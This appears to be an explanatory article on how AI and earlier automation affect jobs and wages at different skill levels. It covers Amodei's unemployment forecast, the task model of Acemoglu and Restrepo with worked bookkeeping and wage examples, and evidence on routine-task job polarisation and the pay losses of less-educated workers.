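# Automation, productivity and jobs at different skill levels: what past labour markets suggest about AI

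## The prediction that AI will make ordinary jobs redundant, and the words needed to test it

Automation is the use of machines or software for tasks that workers used to perform. Mechanical looms took over weaving from artisans in the early nineteenth century. Later, tractors and combine harvesters took over most farm work, automatic exchanges replaced the operators who connected telephone calls by hand, and computers and industrial robots came into use in offices and on assembly lines. Some people lost their livelihoods in each of these changes, but none of the changes left most of the population without work, and average pay in the industrial countries rose many times over during the same two centuries.

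Artificial intelligence has reopened the question of whether that pattern will hold. The systems at issue are mostly large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can then write, analyse documents and produce computer code. Companies increasingly sell them as "agents" that carry out multi-step jobs with little supervision. In a Quinnipiac poll of March 2026, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year before, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen* (2026). Only 30% worried about their own jobs.

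### A forecast with a date on it

The best-known version of the prediction comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In May 2025 he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He was referring to jobs in technology, finance, law and consulting. In the interviewers' account, employers would first stop opening new positions, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally replace staff with AI agents. Amodei was not forecasting a depression; in one scenario he described, cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year and a fifth of people have no job.

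Retellings tend to inflate Amodei's forecast. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), gives the figure as half of white-collar jobs, omitting "entry-level". The forecast also concerns the future, and in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that AI was probably not displacing workers yet, though he would "bet pretty strongly against" a repeat of earlier recoveries. The forecast period runs until May 2030, so it is too early to judge whether he was right. The US has about 170 million workers, and unemployment stood at 4.2% in June 2026. A rate of 10–20% would mean roughly 10 to 27 million more people out of work.

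Amodei's emphasis has shifted since. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, reports that in May 2026 Amodei spoke of automation multiplying what each worker can produce, and a month later he warned that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology. Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that July that he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* now contains recommendations for unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, and an unprecedented level.

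David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in an interview for Issues in Science and Technology's *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?* that the US was short of workers, and that he was worried instead about "devaluation of expertise". He expects a translator whose skill loses its market value to find another job, but probably a worse-paid one. Autor and Amodei agree that AI could hurt a lot of people, but they disagree about whether the harm will appear mainly in unemployment or in pay. A test based only on the unemployment rate would miss most of what Autor fears.

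People who build AI tend to expect mass job loss and people who study labour markets tend not to, according to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*. The division is not strict, as the economist Anton Korinek thinks sufficiently general AI could make labour optional for the economy.

### Tasks, occupations and pay

A hypothetical firm has ten bookkeepers who keep the accounts of 200 small businesses. Each bookkeeper reconciles bank statements, enters invoices, chases missing receipts and explains the results to clients. Each of these units of work is a task, and the occupation of bookkeeping is the bundle of these tasks.

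Economists build their models of automation on this distinction because machines usually take over work one task at a time. Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog whose writer has run an academic journal since the late 1980s, describes how the internet changed many of the tasks involved. The editor still has the job, and now checks many more cited articles because looking one up takes a moment at a desk instead of a walk to the library stacks. Telephone switchboard operators had little other work to fall back on, because their jobs consisted largely of the one task that the machine took over.

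Productivity is output per worker, or per hour of work. Each bookkeeper in the example looks after 20 clients. Suppose software takes over reconciliation and invoice entry, which filled half the week, and each bookkeeper can now look after 40. Productivity has doubled, but how many bookkeepers the firm will employ also depends on how many clients it has. It needs only five for the same 200 clients, but all ten if it grows to 400.

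The labour share is the fraction of the value of output that goes to workers. At a monthly fee of $300 per client, the firm brings in $60,000. If it pays each bookkeeper $4,200, the wage bill is $42,000 and the labour share is 70% (ignoring what the firm buys from other firms). If the fee falls to $200 after the software arrives and the number of clients rises to 400, income rises to $80,000 while the wage bill stays at $42,000. The labour share falls to 52.5%, even though nobody has lost a job or taken a pay cut.

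Pay has to be measured in two ways. The real wage is what pay can buy. If the bookkeeper's pay rises by 5% while prices rise by 2%, the real wage has gone up by about 3%. The relative wage compares one group's pay with another's. If the pay of the accountant who supervises the bookkeepers rises from $7,000 to $8,400 over the same period, the bookkeeper's relative wage falls from 60% of the accountant's pay to 52.5%. The bookkeeper can buy more than before but has fallen further behind the accountant. Someone who says that a technology "hurt" or "helped" bookkeepers could therefore be right either way, depending on which measure they mean, and many arguments about automation arise because people don't say which.

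### Four steps from a capable machine to a redundant worker

For AI to make an occupation's workers redundant in the sense that most people fear, four things have to happen:

1. AI can do the tasks that make up the occupation.
2. Firms adopt AI for those tasks.
3. The occupation shrinks.
4. The workers it sheds find no comparable work.

Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, identifies three premises in the alarmed position: AI will be able to do the work, employers will adopt it, and too few new jobs will appear. It helps to separate the shrinking of an occupation from what happens to its workers, because Amodei's forecast covers both, with half of entry-level office jobs disappearing and unemployment of 10–20%. Unemployment would reach that level only if most of the people who lose their jobs, or are never hired, fail to find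 other work.

The evidence that AI can do single tasks is strong. OpenAI's GDPval test consists of 1,320 pieces of work from 44 occupations that account for a large part of US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote them, and each takes about seven hours. On a subset of 220, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, as equal to or better than the human's 83% of the time. The evidence is weaker for whole occupations. McCrory found that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. That finding seems to reflect what people use Claude for, which may lag well behind what it could do. Amodei adds that gaps tend to close within months, since developers collect the tasks on which a model fails and train the next one on them. The bookkeeping firm might find that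 AI reconciles statements perfectly, yet still need someone to telephone the client who never sends receipts. The two sides dispute how long that will remain true.

Adoption is slower than the sales of AI products might suggest. The US Census Bureau's survey finds that about 20% of firms use AI at all, while more than 40% of employed people in a household survey use it at work. Most firms that use it do so in only one or two functions, or only now and then. Personal computers had a similar delay. Firms bought them throughout the 1980s, but measurable economic returns did not appear until the late 1990s, after companies had retrained staff and reorganised around the machines. Amodei replies that his one-to-five-year range already includes slow adoption, and he suspects that AI able to do most jobs will exist well before the five years are up. In his view, slow adoption only postpones the effect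 on jobs. Postponement would still help workers, however. Autor points out that occupational change mostly happens between generations, as when a translator's children choose data science, so a slow transition lets many of the job reductions happen through retirement instead of layoffs.

Whether the occupation then shrinks depends on how much more of the product people want. Amodei accepts the optimistic argument that when machines do 90% of a job, workers can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. That keeps them all employed only if people buy ten times the output. Tawil gives the counterexample of a supermarket that replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one attendant. Productivity per worker rises, but three jobs disappear because shoppers do not buy more groceries when the checkout is automatic. Firms also have some choice. Amodei distinguishes customers who want to do the same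 work with fewer people from those who want to do more with the same number. He says Anthropic is thinking about how to steer companies towards the latter, though he expects the market to produce both. An occupation can also shrink without dismissals if firms hire no juniors, which is why his forecast singles out entry-level jobs.

People who agree on every other step disagree on the last one. In an interview for Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, the labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards readily accepted that a technology company might need 20 workers where it once needed 200, but she rejected the inference that this would lead to a permanent "idle class". Most of the other 180 would find new jobs, she said, since the average spell of unemployment lasts less than three months. She also argued that too few people work in exposed jobs for a catastrophe. That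 argument is weaker, because it relies on the size of the technology sector, while Amodei's claim covers office work in general. His reply to her main point is that entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law call for similar general abilities, so a person shut out of one can normally move to another, but not if a technology enters all three at once.

The word "comparable" is important in that step. A bookkeeper who ends up stocking shelves still counts as employed, so the unemployment rate will not reflect the change.

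### What makes a job "high-skill"

Forecasts about who is at risk usually sort jobs by skill, which economists measure in several ways. Schooling is the easiest measure because surveys record it, but it describes the worker rather than the job. Edwards, for example, has a doctorate in economics but mainly writes a column and hosts a podcast. Employers' requirements also change with the labour market. Edwards recalls that in the Great Recession the same job, with the same title, suddenly required a master's degree.

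Another method ranks occupations by average pay. This is more informative because pay reflects what employers will give for the work, but automation itself changes pay. A ranking by pay can show that an occupation was valuable last year without giving any reason to expect it to stay valuable.

Autor prefers to look at expertise, the ability to do specialised tasks that most workers cannot do without training. He argues that people earn more when their expertise is scarce, however important the job is. School crossing guards and bus drivers are responsible for children's safety, but they earn little because most adults could learn the work quickly.

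None of these measures can be used to tell whether a machine can do the work. Taxi drivers needed little schooling, but their knowledge of streets and routes was worth money until phones made it available to everyone. Translation takes years of study, but software now does much of the work. Looking after toddlers in a daycare centre pays badly, but a language model can do very little of it. Tawil's list of workers who are probably safe for the immediate future includes therapists and judges as well as construction and food service workers, even though these jobs differ widely by any measure of skill.

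Skill may still protect people within an occupation. Amodei observes that Claude models went from mediocre to strong to very strong at coding, and he expects the same progression in other office work, so that the weakest performers lose out before the best. He also doubts that manual work will stay safe for long, because capable AI would speed up the development of robots.

### Why there is no fixed amount of work

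The quantity of work depends on what people want and can afford, and automation changes what they can afford. The lump-of-labour fallacy is the assumption that this quantity is fixed, so that every hour of work a machine takes over is an hour lost to people. When the bookkeeping firm cuts its monthly fee from $300 to $200, its original 200 clients save a total of $20,000 a month. One client, a café owner, might spend the savings on a weekend waiter. If the firm had kept the fee at $300, its owners or staff would have received the money and spent or invested it instead.

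About 250 years ago, 90% of Americans lived on farms, and the proportion is now in the low single digits. If the amount of work had been fixed, mechanised farming would have left most of the country without work. Instead, people moved into factories and later into offices, and many took up new kinds of work. Tawil notes that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940.

Critics accused Amodei of the lump-of-labour fallacy after his 2025 forecast. The charge is mistaken, since he cites the history of farming himself and says outright that the amount of work is not fixed. He argues that AI would also be good at the new jobs. The total amount of work can grow without limit while machines do all the additional work, so pointing out that the total is not fixed does not refute this.

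Early in the nineteenth century, the British economist David Ricardo came to think that machinery could make workers worse off. Events seemed to prove him wrong, but according to a speaker in The Ringer (2026), Paul Samuelson's 1989 paper "Ricardo Was Right" concluded that technology can do such damage. Workers can be worse off even when there is plenty of work, if the wage is too low to live on.

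Even when the total number of jobs holds up and average pay rises, the gains and losses fall on different people. Autor points out that if a million jobs vanish and a million appear, the people who take the new jobs are not usually those who lost the old ones. An average improvement of 5% might combine ruinous losses for some with large gains for others. When the mechanised loom spread, hand-weavers' wages and employment both fell sharply, and many thousands of them lost their trade, even though the country was growing richer.

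## How the task model explains wages when machines take over work

The hand-weavers lost pay while the country grew richer. The theory of technology and wages that labour economists mostly relied on in the 1990s could not produce that result. The theory goes back to the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, who in 1974 described inequality as a race between technology and education. Technology raises employers' demand for educated workers, education raises the supply, and the pay gap widens when demand grows faster than supply.

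The usual version, known as skill-biased technological change, has two kinds of worker, skilled and unskilled (in practice, with and without a college education). Technology multiplies the output of each kind at everything they do. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Unpacking Skill Bias*, give the central equation, which in words is:

growth in the pay gap = (σ − 1)/σ × growth in skilled workers' relative productivity − 1/σ × growth in their relative numbers

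The symbol σ measures how readily employers replace one kind of worker with the other. Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy estimated it at about 1.4 in a 1992 study, which makes the first multiplier 0.29. Skilled workers' relative productivity must rise by 3.5% to widen the pay gap by 1%. With that estimate and an assumption of steady technological progress, the equation matched the extra pay of American college graduates fairly well.

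The theory did poorly at explaining the level of unskilled workers' pay. It predicts that they gain when skilled workers become more productive, because the two kinds of work complement each other. For example, engineers who design more products create more for others to build. New technology can widen the pay gap between the two groups, but it cannot make unskilled workers poorer unless the technology gets worse. Yet the real wages of less-educated Americans fell notably over the four decades before 2020. Economists who used the theory could attribute the fall to institutions, such as unions and minimum wages, but not to technology.

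The theory also implied more technological progress than actually occurred. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that skilled workers' productivity would have needed to grow by 11.3% a year to explain the rise in the college pay gap between 1963 and 1987. That alone would have raised total factor productivity (output growth that extra workers and machines do not explain) by at least 1.9% a year, but it actually grew by 1.2%. Finally, a theory with only two kinds of worker could not explain why the occupations that shrank were middle-skill ones, such as clerical and factory production jobs.

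### Giving each task to whoever does it most cheaply

The alternative starts from tasks instead of workers. In 1998 Joseph Zeira modelled growth as a series of inventions that move production from labour to machines, one product line at a time. Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane applied the idea to inequality in 2003, and in 2011 Acemoglu and Autor combined a range of tasks, ordered by complexity, with low-, middle- and high-skilled workers. In 2018 Acemoglu and Restrepo added the creation of new tasks. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) traces this history and sets out a general version of the model.

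Making any product requires a range of tasks. A smartphone needs design, chip manufacturing, assembly, quality control, advertising and delivery. Each task can be done by some kinds of worker and perhaps by some kind of machine, and firms choose whichever costs least per unit of work done.

The cost of a task depends on the worker's pay as well as speed. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour and reconciles six bank statements in that time, at $5 each. An accountant earns $60 and reconciles nine, at $6.67 each. The firm gives the task to the bookkeeper, although the accountant is faster. If new software can do it for $1 a statement, the firm uses the software instead. In this model, automation means that a machine becomes able to do a task it could not do before, at a lower cost than the worker.

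The model determines wages and the division of tasks together. If more bookkeepers want work than firms want to hire, their pay falls until they all have work, because at lower wages they become the cheapest choice for some tasks that other people used to do. The basic model therefore has no unemployment, and a fall in demand for a group's labour reduces its pay but not its employment. *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023), a review of the field, instead lets people work less when wages fall, so a group's employment drops along with its pay.

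Two of the model's simplifications matter for AI. The first is that machines and workers are perfect substitutes within a task. That is reasonable for a welding robot, but Restrepo concedes that some customers prefer to deal with a person. The second is that every group of workers keeps some tasks that neither machines nor other workers can do. Acemoglu and colleagues assume this partly to guarantee that the model has a sensible solution, and they point out that it prevents technology from making any group completely redundant. The model therefore cannot be used to refute a forecast like Amodei's.

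### What happens to the wage when three tasks move

Imagine an economy with 100 tasks, in which buyers spend the same amount on each, and only one kind of worker. Workers do 60 of the tasks and machines do 40. Since each task receives 1% of all spending, workers receive 60% of the value of output. Dividing by the number of workers gives the wage:

wage = labour's share of tasks × output per worker

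If output per worker is $100 a day, the wage is $60. The wage can change only if one of the two terms on the right changes, so

wage growth = growth in output per worker − percentage fall in labour's share of tasks

The growth in output is the productivity effect and the loss of tasks is the displacement effect. (The percentages below are differences in natural logarithms, which is what allows them to be added and subtracted. For small changes they are almost the same as ordinary percentages.)

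If machines take over three of the workers' 60 tasks, labour's share of tasks falls from 60% to 57%, a displacement effect of about 5.1%. The productivity effect depends on how much cheaper the machines are. If they cost 30% less than workers did, the money that used to buy one unit of these tasks buys 1.43 units. The logarithm of 1.43 is 0.36, and the three tasks make up 3% of spending, so total output rises by 3% of 0.36, or about 1.1%. The wage therefore falls by about 4%, from $60 to $57.60. This calculation uses prices from before the change. As the tasks move, wages fall and machine rents rise, which reduces the output gain to about 0.9%.

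If the machines cost 90% less than the worker, output rises by about 6.9% and the wage by nearly 2%. The wage stays the same when the machine costs about 18% as much as the worker, because the two effects cancel. A machine that costs more than that, but still less than the worker, raises output and lowers the wage.

The break-even point depends mainly on how much of the work people still do. If workers did only 40 of the 100 tasks, losing three would take away a larger share of their work, and wages would rise only if a machine cost less than a tenth as much as a worker.

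Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, called machines that are just good enough to replace people "so-so" technologies. A firm will install such a machine for a saving of 5%, because it compares only its own costs. If machines take over three tasks, a 5% saving raises output by about 0.15%, while the displacement effect is still 5.1%. The supermarket kiosk may be an example, since it saves the shop some wages but scans groceries no better than the cashier did. If an excellent machine and a mediocre one would take over the same tasks, the excellent one harms workers less, because it displaces them equally but adds more to output.

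The task model also avoids the older theory's difficulty with productivity. Relative pay depends on which tasks move to machines, while productivity depends on how much money the move saves, so pay can change a lot while productivity barely changes. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that if automation cuts the cost of a task by 30%, their figure for industrial robots, it could explain the whole rise in the college pay gap from 1963 to 1987 with productivity growth of only 0.54% a year.

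### The same machines when their supply is unlimited

The 4% fall in the wage applies when the stock of machines is fixed. If three more tasks need machines and nobody can build more machines, the rent on existing machines rises by more than 8%. Their owners then receive all of the gain from automation and part of what workers used to earn.

Suppose instead that firms can always get more machines at the same price. At the old wages, the new machines cut the cost of the product by about 1.1%. Competition forces the product's price down to its cost, and the price of machines does not change, so wages must rise to absorb the whole saving. Wages make up 60% of all costs, so they rise by 1.1% divided by 0.6, or about 1.8%.

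The displacement effect is still 5.1% and labour's share still falls to 57%. The productivity effect is larger, because firms buy about 15% more machines and output per worker rises by 6.9%.

| Machine's cost compared with the worker's | Supply of machines | Productivity effect | Displacement effect | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% less | Fixed | +1.1% | −5.1% | −4.0% |
| 90% less | Fixed | +6.9% | −5.1% | +1.8% |
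| 30% less | Unlimited at a fixed price | +6.9% | −5.1% | +1.8% |

(The last two rows match by coincidence.) Firms can rarely expand their stock of machines immediately but can usually do so over a decade or two, so the first row is closer to the short run and the last row to the long run. For AI, much depends on how quickly suppliers can add chips, data centres and electricity.

Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, show that this result does not depend on the simple set-up. They allow any number of goods and kinds of worker, and any improvement in technology that does not raise costs. They assume that doubling all inputs doubles output, that markets are competitive and that the interest rate is constant. Under those conditions the average real wage rises as long as investment goods, such as machinery, do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Most data suggest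 that they have become relatively cheaper. Even if investment goods do become relatively more expensive, at least one kind of worker must gain.

The extra output is divided between machine owners and workers. Owners of additional machines receive only what those machines add, so their income does not reduce what workers earn. If new machines are also getting cheaper, owners of old ones earn less from them than before. The rest of the extra output goes to workers, because labour is the one input that cannot be manufactured.

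That argument is strong against the claim that automation must impoverish workers in general, but each of its assumptions can fail. If robots needed a scarce mineral, the gains might go to the mine owners. If technology reduced competition, firms could raise their margins and keep the savings. Caselli and Manning also compare economies only after they have fully adjusted to a technology, so their results don't cover the transition, which may last most of a worker's career. They set aside the case in which machines can do everything people can. Labour would then no longer be scarce, and in their model wages would fall to zero along with the prices of all goods. *Robot arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019), the published version, is a little more cautious and calls it "unlikely" that new technology would lower every worker's wages.

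### How one group can lose while the average rises

With several kinds of worker, Acemoglu and colleagues derive this equation for the pay of each group:

change in the group's wage = 1/λ × (growth in output − share of the group's tasks lost to machines)

λ measures how easily buyers replace one task with another when prices change. Equal spending on every task, as in the example, means that λ is 1. The model assumes a value below 1 because tasks are usually poor substitutes for each other. Cheaper tyres, for example, do not make up for a missing steering wheel. A lower λ makes wage losses more unequal. If λ is 0.5, the wages of a group that loses 10% of its tasks fall about 20% behind those of a group that loses none.

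A second equation determines the overall level of wage changes. The wage changes of all groups, weighted by each group's share of income, must add up to the gain in total factor productivity. This is Caselli and Manning's average result, and it relies on the same assumption that the supply of machines is unlimited.

Suppose clerical, service and professional workers each do 20 of the 60 human tasks, and each group can do only its own work. Machines that cost 30% less then take over three clerical tasks, and output rises by about 7%. Service and professional workers keep all their tasks, so their pay also rises by 7%. Clerical workers lose 15% of their tasks, and their pay falls by about 9%. Average pay across the three groups still rises by 1.8%.

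Clerical workers would probably not take a 9% pay cut without looking for other work. Some would apply for jobs in shops, restaurants and care homes, and because their wages have fallen, employers there would hire them for tasks that service workers used to do. Service workers' pay would then fall too, and some of them would compete with still other groups. Acemoglu and colleagues call these ripple effects.

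| Who can do whose work | Clerical pay | Service pay | Professional pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can switch | −9% | +7% | +7% |
| Clerical and service workers are interchangeable | −1% | −1% | +7% |
| All three groups are interchangeable | +2% | +2% | +2% |

When clerical and service workers are interchangeable, service workers' wages go from a 7% gain to a 1% loss, even though machines have taken over none of their work. This mechanism is one explanation for how automating middle-paid jobs can lower pay at the bottom. Clerical workers do better than they otherwise would because service workers now share the downward pressure on wages. The average gain hardly depends on which workers compete with each other, since the machines save the same amount of money in every row.

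The full model represents these links with a "propagation matrix", a grid with one row and one column for each group. Each entry shows how a fall in demand for one group affects another group's pay, counting the direct competition and all the later rounds. Whatever the numbers are, ripples always reduce the loss to the group that machines hit directly, and no other group can lose more from that fall in demand than that group does.

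Automation therefore lowers a group's real wage only when the lost tasks are concentrated in that group, its members cannot easily move into work that has not been automated, and the machines save little money. If every group lost the same proportion of its tasks, all wages would rise together. If the savings were large enough, the productivity effect would outweigh even a concentrated loss. Caselli and Manning reach a similar conclusion about movement between jobs with a different argument. When people can choose their occupation freely at the start of their careers, relative wages stay fixed in the long run, and every occupation gains from better technology. A 50-year-old payroll clerk has much less freedom to choose an occupation than a school leaver.

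### Four kinds of technology that affect pay differently

The older theory treated every invention as making workers or machines more productive at everything they do. In the task model, the effect on wages depends on how the invention affects individual tasks.

In the task model, technology that makes workers faster at tasks they already do, such as a better hammer for carpenters, does not necessarily raise their pay. If carpenters produce more and buyers want only a little more carpentry, the price of carpentry falls by more than output rises. With the same three equal groups as before, no movement between them and λ at 0.5, a tool that makes clerical workers 10% more productive lowers their own real pay by about 3% and raises everyone else's by about 7%. Clerical pay would rise instead if demand for clerical work responded strongly to its price, or if the tool allowed clerical workers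 to win tasks from other groups.

Sometimes machines get better at tasks they already do, as when a firm replaces old inventory software with a faster system, or a steam engine with an electric motor. No worker loses a task, production becomes cheaper, and in the basic model everybody's pay rises by the same percentage. If λ is below 1, the labour share also rises. These gains are less certain if machines improve at all tasks, because machines may then become the cheapest choice for some tasks that people still do.

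**Automation.** Machines take over tasks from workers, with the effects described above. In the basic model this always lowers the labour share. Restrepo finds the result less clear-cut for a whole economy, because spending may shift between firms and industries that use different amounts of labour, but expects these shifts to be small. Moving work abroad has much the same effect, since an American assembly worker loses the job whether it goes to a robot or to a factory in Vietnam.

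**New tasks.** Radiography created the work of radiologists, and smartphones with satellite navigation made app-based delivery jobs possible. New tasks that people do better than machines raise output and widen the range of work for people. The wider range of work is called the reinstatement effect. Higher output and the reinstatement effect both raise pay, so the workers who get the new tasks always gain. Other groups gain through ripple effects, because those workers become more expensive and leave some of their old tasks to others.

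*Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) describes new labour-intensive tasks as the most powerful force working against displacement. Higher productivity can raise wages, but it cannot undo the fall in the labour share that comes from losing tasks. In the example, labour's share fell from 60% to 57% whether wages rose or fell. If new human tasks are added to the existing 100 and spending is spread evenly over all of them, it takes seven or eight to bring the share back to 60%, because each one also increases the total. If they instead replace tasks that machines did, three are enough.

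One invention can belong to several of these categories. Computers took over payroll and record-keeping from clerks, but they also led to new products and to the occupation of programmer. A language model automates a task when it reconciles statements for the bookkeeping firm, and it is a better tool when it drafts a letter that the bookkeeper corrects. The effect of such a technology on pay depends on how much it does of each, which the task model cannot determine. Economists have to estimate this from records of who did which tasks, and what they earned, before and after the machines arrived.

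## Which workers lost ground to computers and industrial robots

In 1939 the US Labor Department published a catalogue of occupations to help public employment offices match people with jobs. Its examiners visited workplaces and rated each occupation on characteristics such as training time, physical demands and required aptitudes. By 1977 the catalogue covered more than 12,000 occupations. Although it wasn't designed with computers in mind, it recorded what people did at work before and during the spread of computers. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) used that record to test a simple idea about what computers do.

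### Work that follows rules

Twentieth-century computers followed programmed instructions, so they could take over a task only if somebody could write down complete rules for it. Autor and colleagues call such tasks routine. Examples include calculating a payroll and moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line.

The word can mislead, because routine tasks are not necessarily easy, and easy tasks are not necessarily routine. Most adults can drive through city traffic or read a scrawled cheque, but none of them could list the rules they follow. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had put it this way in 1966: "We can know more than we can tell". (Software now does both of these things, because it learns from examples instead of following written rules.)

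Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, explain that earlier studies had measured the demand for skill by workers' schooling, and that the 2003 paper looked at tasks instead. The hypothesis makes a different prediction for each kind of task:

| Kind of task | Examples | Effect of computers on workers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, with information | Calculating, record-keeping, connecting calls | Replace them |
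| Routine, manual | Repetitive assembly, watching the temperature of a steel line | Replace them |
| Non-routine, with information | Legal research, managing people, solving production problems | Make them more productive |
| Non-routine, manual | Driving in traffic | Little effect either way |

The cause is the price of computing power, which had fallen more than a trillion-fold. In the model, computers and clerks are interchangeable in routine work, so the pay for a given amount of routine work falls with the cost of a computer that could do it. Firms then want more calculation and record-keeping because it is cheaper, but computers supply all of the increase. Clerks who are reasonably good at other things leave for non-routine work, which now pays better because a lawyer with a fast bibliographic search or a manager with up-to-date sales figures gets more done.

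Office technology in the nineteenth century had the opposite effect. It created a great deal of information that only people could process, so the number of clerks rose quickly. Computers also created more information, but they could process it themselves.

### What the job ratings showed

Autor and colleagues combined the catalogue's ratings with census and survey data on American workers from 1960 to 1998. They chose one rating to represent each kind of task, except non-routine work with information, which had two. They scored every job by its place in the 1960 ranking, so the average score for each kind of task was 50 in 1960. A later average of 60 would mean that the typical worker's job required more of that task than 60% of jobs did in 1960.

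Between 1970 and 1998 the average for managing and communicating rose by 11.5 points and the average for mathematical reasoning by 6.8. The average for routine work with information fell by 8.7 points and the average for routine manual work by 4.3. Both kinds of routine work had been growing in the 1960s, before computers were common in workplaces.

The timing fits, but a comparison of 140 industries gives stronger evidence, because many other things also changed after 1970. Industries with 10 percentage points more routine work in 1960 had about 13 percentage points more of their workers using a computer on the job by 1997. Routine work gave way to non-routine work in the industries that computerised fastest, and this link was weak or absent in the 1960s. The shift also took place among workers with the same schooling, so it was not just a result of Americans staying longer in education.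 It took place among both men and women.

Autor and colleagues estimate that these changes explain 60% of the growth in employers' relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that came from changes in the work done within the same occupations. Secretaries, for example, did different work in 1991 than in 1977, which a count of job titles would miss.

The measures are crude. Routine manual work, for example, is rated by finger dexterity, which non-routine jobs such as surgery also require. The share of routine work in 1960 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in how fast industries later computerised. But such errors tend to blur a real pattern, and are unlikely to create one that appears in the expected industries and decades.

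### Why the middle shrank

Job polarisation is the growth of high-paid and low-paid occupations while those in the middle shrink. The routine-task hypothesis predicts it because people who did routine work in the 1970s, such as office clerks and machine operators, earned middling wages. Managers, lawyers and engineers, who were mostly near the top of the pay ranking, did work that computers helped with. Computers could do hardly any of the work of cleaners, waiters and care assistants, who were near the bottom.

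Employment changed as predicted. Autor calculated in 2015 that sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60% of American employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012. Maarten Goos, Alan Manning and Anna Salomons found in 2014 that the share of middle-paid jobs in 16 Western European countries fell by about nine percentage points between 1993 and 2010, while the shares of the best-paid and worst-paid jobs grew.

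The hypothesis explains the decline of middle-skill jobs better than the growth of low-skill ones. If computers don't affect cleaning or waiting at tables, those jobs grow only because people who would once have become clerks or machinists take them instead, or because richer customers buy more services. In the 2003 data, non-routine manual work declined in every decade, though more slowly after the 1960s. The catalogue's thin coverage of service jobs may have hidden some of the change.

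The number of jobs at the bottom grew, but their pay did not improve. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, real hourly pay in the US grew by 1.5–2% a year in the 1960s and 1970s at every level of education. After 1980 it kept growing for graduates but stagnated for everyone else, and in some periods it fell for men with no more than a high-school diploma.

Which workers lose ground to automation depends on which tasks the new machines can do, so it isn't always those in middle-paid jobs. Restrepo points out that spinning and weaving machines took work from skilled artisans, and that women and children often tended the machines. That wave of automation replaced skilled workers with cheaper labour, while robots and software took tasks from people in middle-paid jobs.

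### Measuring the tasks that 500 groups lost

Nobody records which tasks machines have taken over from people, so Acemoglu and Restrepo developed an indirect measure in a 2022 paper, and Acemoglu and colleagues used it again in 2025. The measure relies on the task model's result that automation lowers the labour share.

Acemoglu and Restrepo start with the fall in each industry's labour share between 1987 and 2016. Many things can lower the labour share, so they keep only the part of the fall associated with three signs of automation: the spread of robots, spending on specialised machinery and spending on specialised software. Together these account for half of the differences between industries in how much the labour share fell.

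Next they divide each industry's loss among its workers. They assume that only people in routine jobs lose tasks, and that within those jobs everyone loses at the same rate. Suppose automation lowers the labour share in carmaking by 10%, and one group's carworkers are twice as likely as the average carworker to have routine jobs. By this method, the group loses 20% of its carmaking tasks. If it earns half its wages in carmaking and half in an industry with no automation, its total loss is 10%.

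Each of the 500 groups is a combination of education, sex, age, ethnicity and birthplace. A typical group might be white, American-born men aged 36 to 45 with a high-school diploma. The average American worker's group lost 19% of its tasks between 1980 and 2016. Groups without a college education lost 20–30%, while college graduates lost few.

Acemoglu and colleagues then compared these losses with changes in pay and working hours. A group that lost 10 percentage points more of its tasks saw its hourly wage fall by 12% relative to other groups, and worked 8.2% fewer hours per person. These estimates hold constant each group's gains from new kinds of work. Without that adjustment, they rise to 16.5% for wages and 22.5% for hours, because the groups that lost the most tasks also gained the fewest new ones, and the calculation attributes the effects of both to automation.

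The wage result is more robust than the hours result, ranging from 12% to 17% with different sets of controls, compared with 8% to 26% for hours. Automation and new tasks together account for 67% of the differences in wage growth between groups, with automation contributing about two-thirds of that share. These two factors do not explain wage differences within a group.

### Falling behind and getting poorer

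The 12% is a fall in relative pay, not necessarily a pay cut. Payroll clerks who lose 7% while nurses gain 5% fall behind by the same 12 points as clerks who gain 3% while nurses gain 15%. Comparing groups cannot distinguish these cases, because any effect of automation that changes everybody's pay equally, including the productivity effect, cancels out.

The comparison also leaves out indirect effects on other workers. If displaced clerks become receptionists and push down receptionists' pay, the gap between the two groups understates the harm to both.

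To estimate real wages, Acemoglu and colleagues had to put numbers into the wage equation of the task model. The most important is how much a firm saves when it automates a task. They took the 30% figure for industrial robots and applied it to machinery and software too. On that assumption, automation between 1980 and 2016 changed real wages as follows:

| Education | Effect on real wage | Effect if displaced workers could not compete for other groups' work |
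|---|---|---|
| No high-school diploma | −8.1% | −16.2% |
| High-school diploma | −4.3% | −10.1% |
| College degree | +17.6% | not given |
| Postgraduate degree | +22.9% | not given |

High-school graduates' real loss of 4.3% over 36 years is small, around a tenth of a percent a year, but they fell substantially behind college graduates, by more than 20 points. Both the size and the sign of the real loss depend on the 30% cost saving. If software saved firms much more than robots did, high-school graduates may have gained a little from automation in absolute terms while falling just as far behind.

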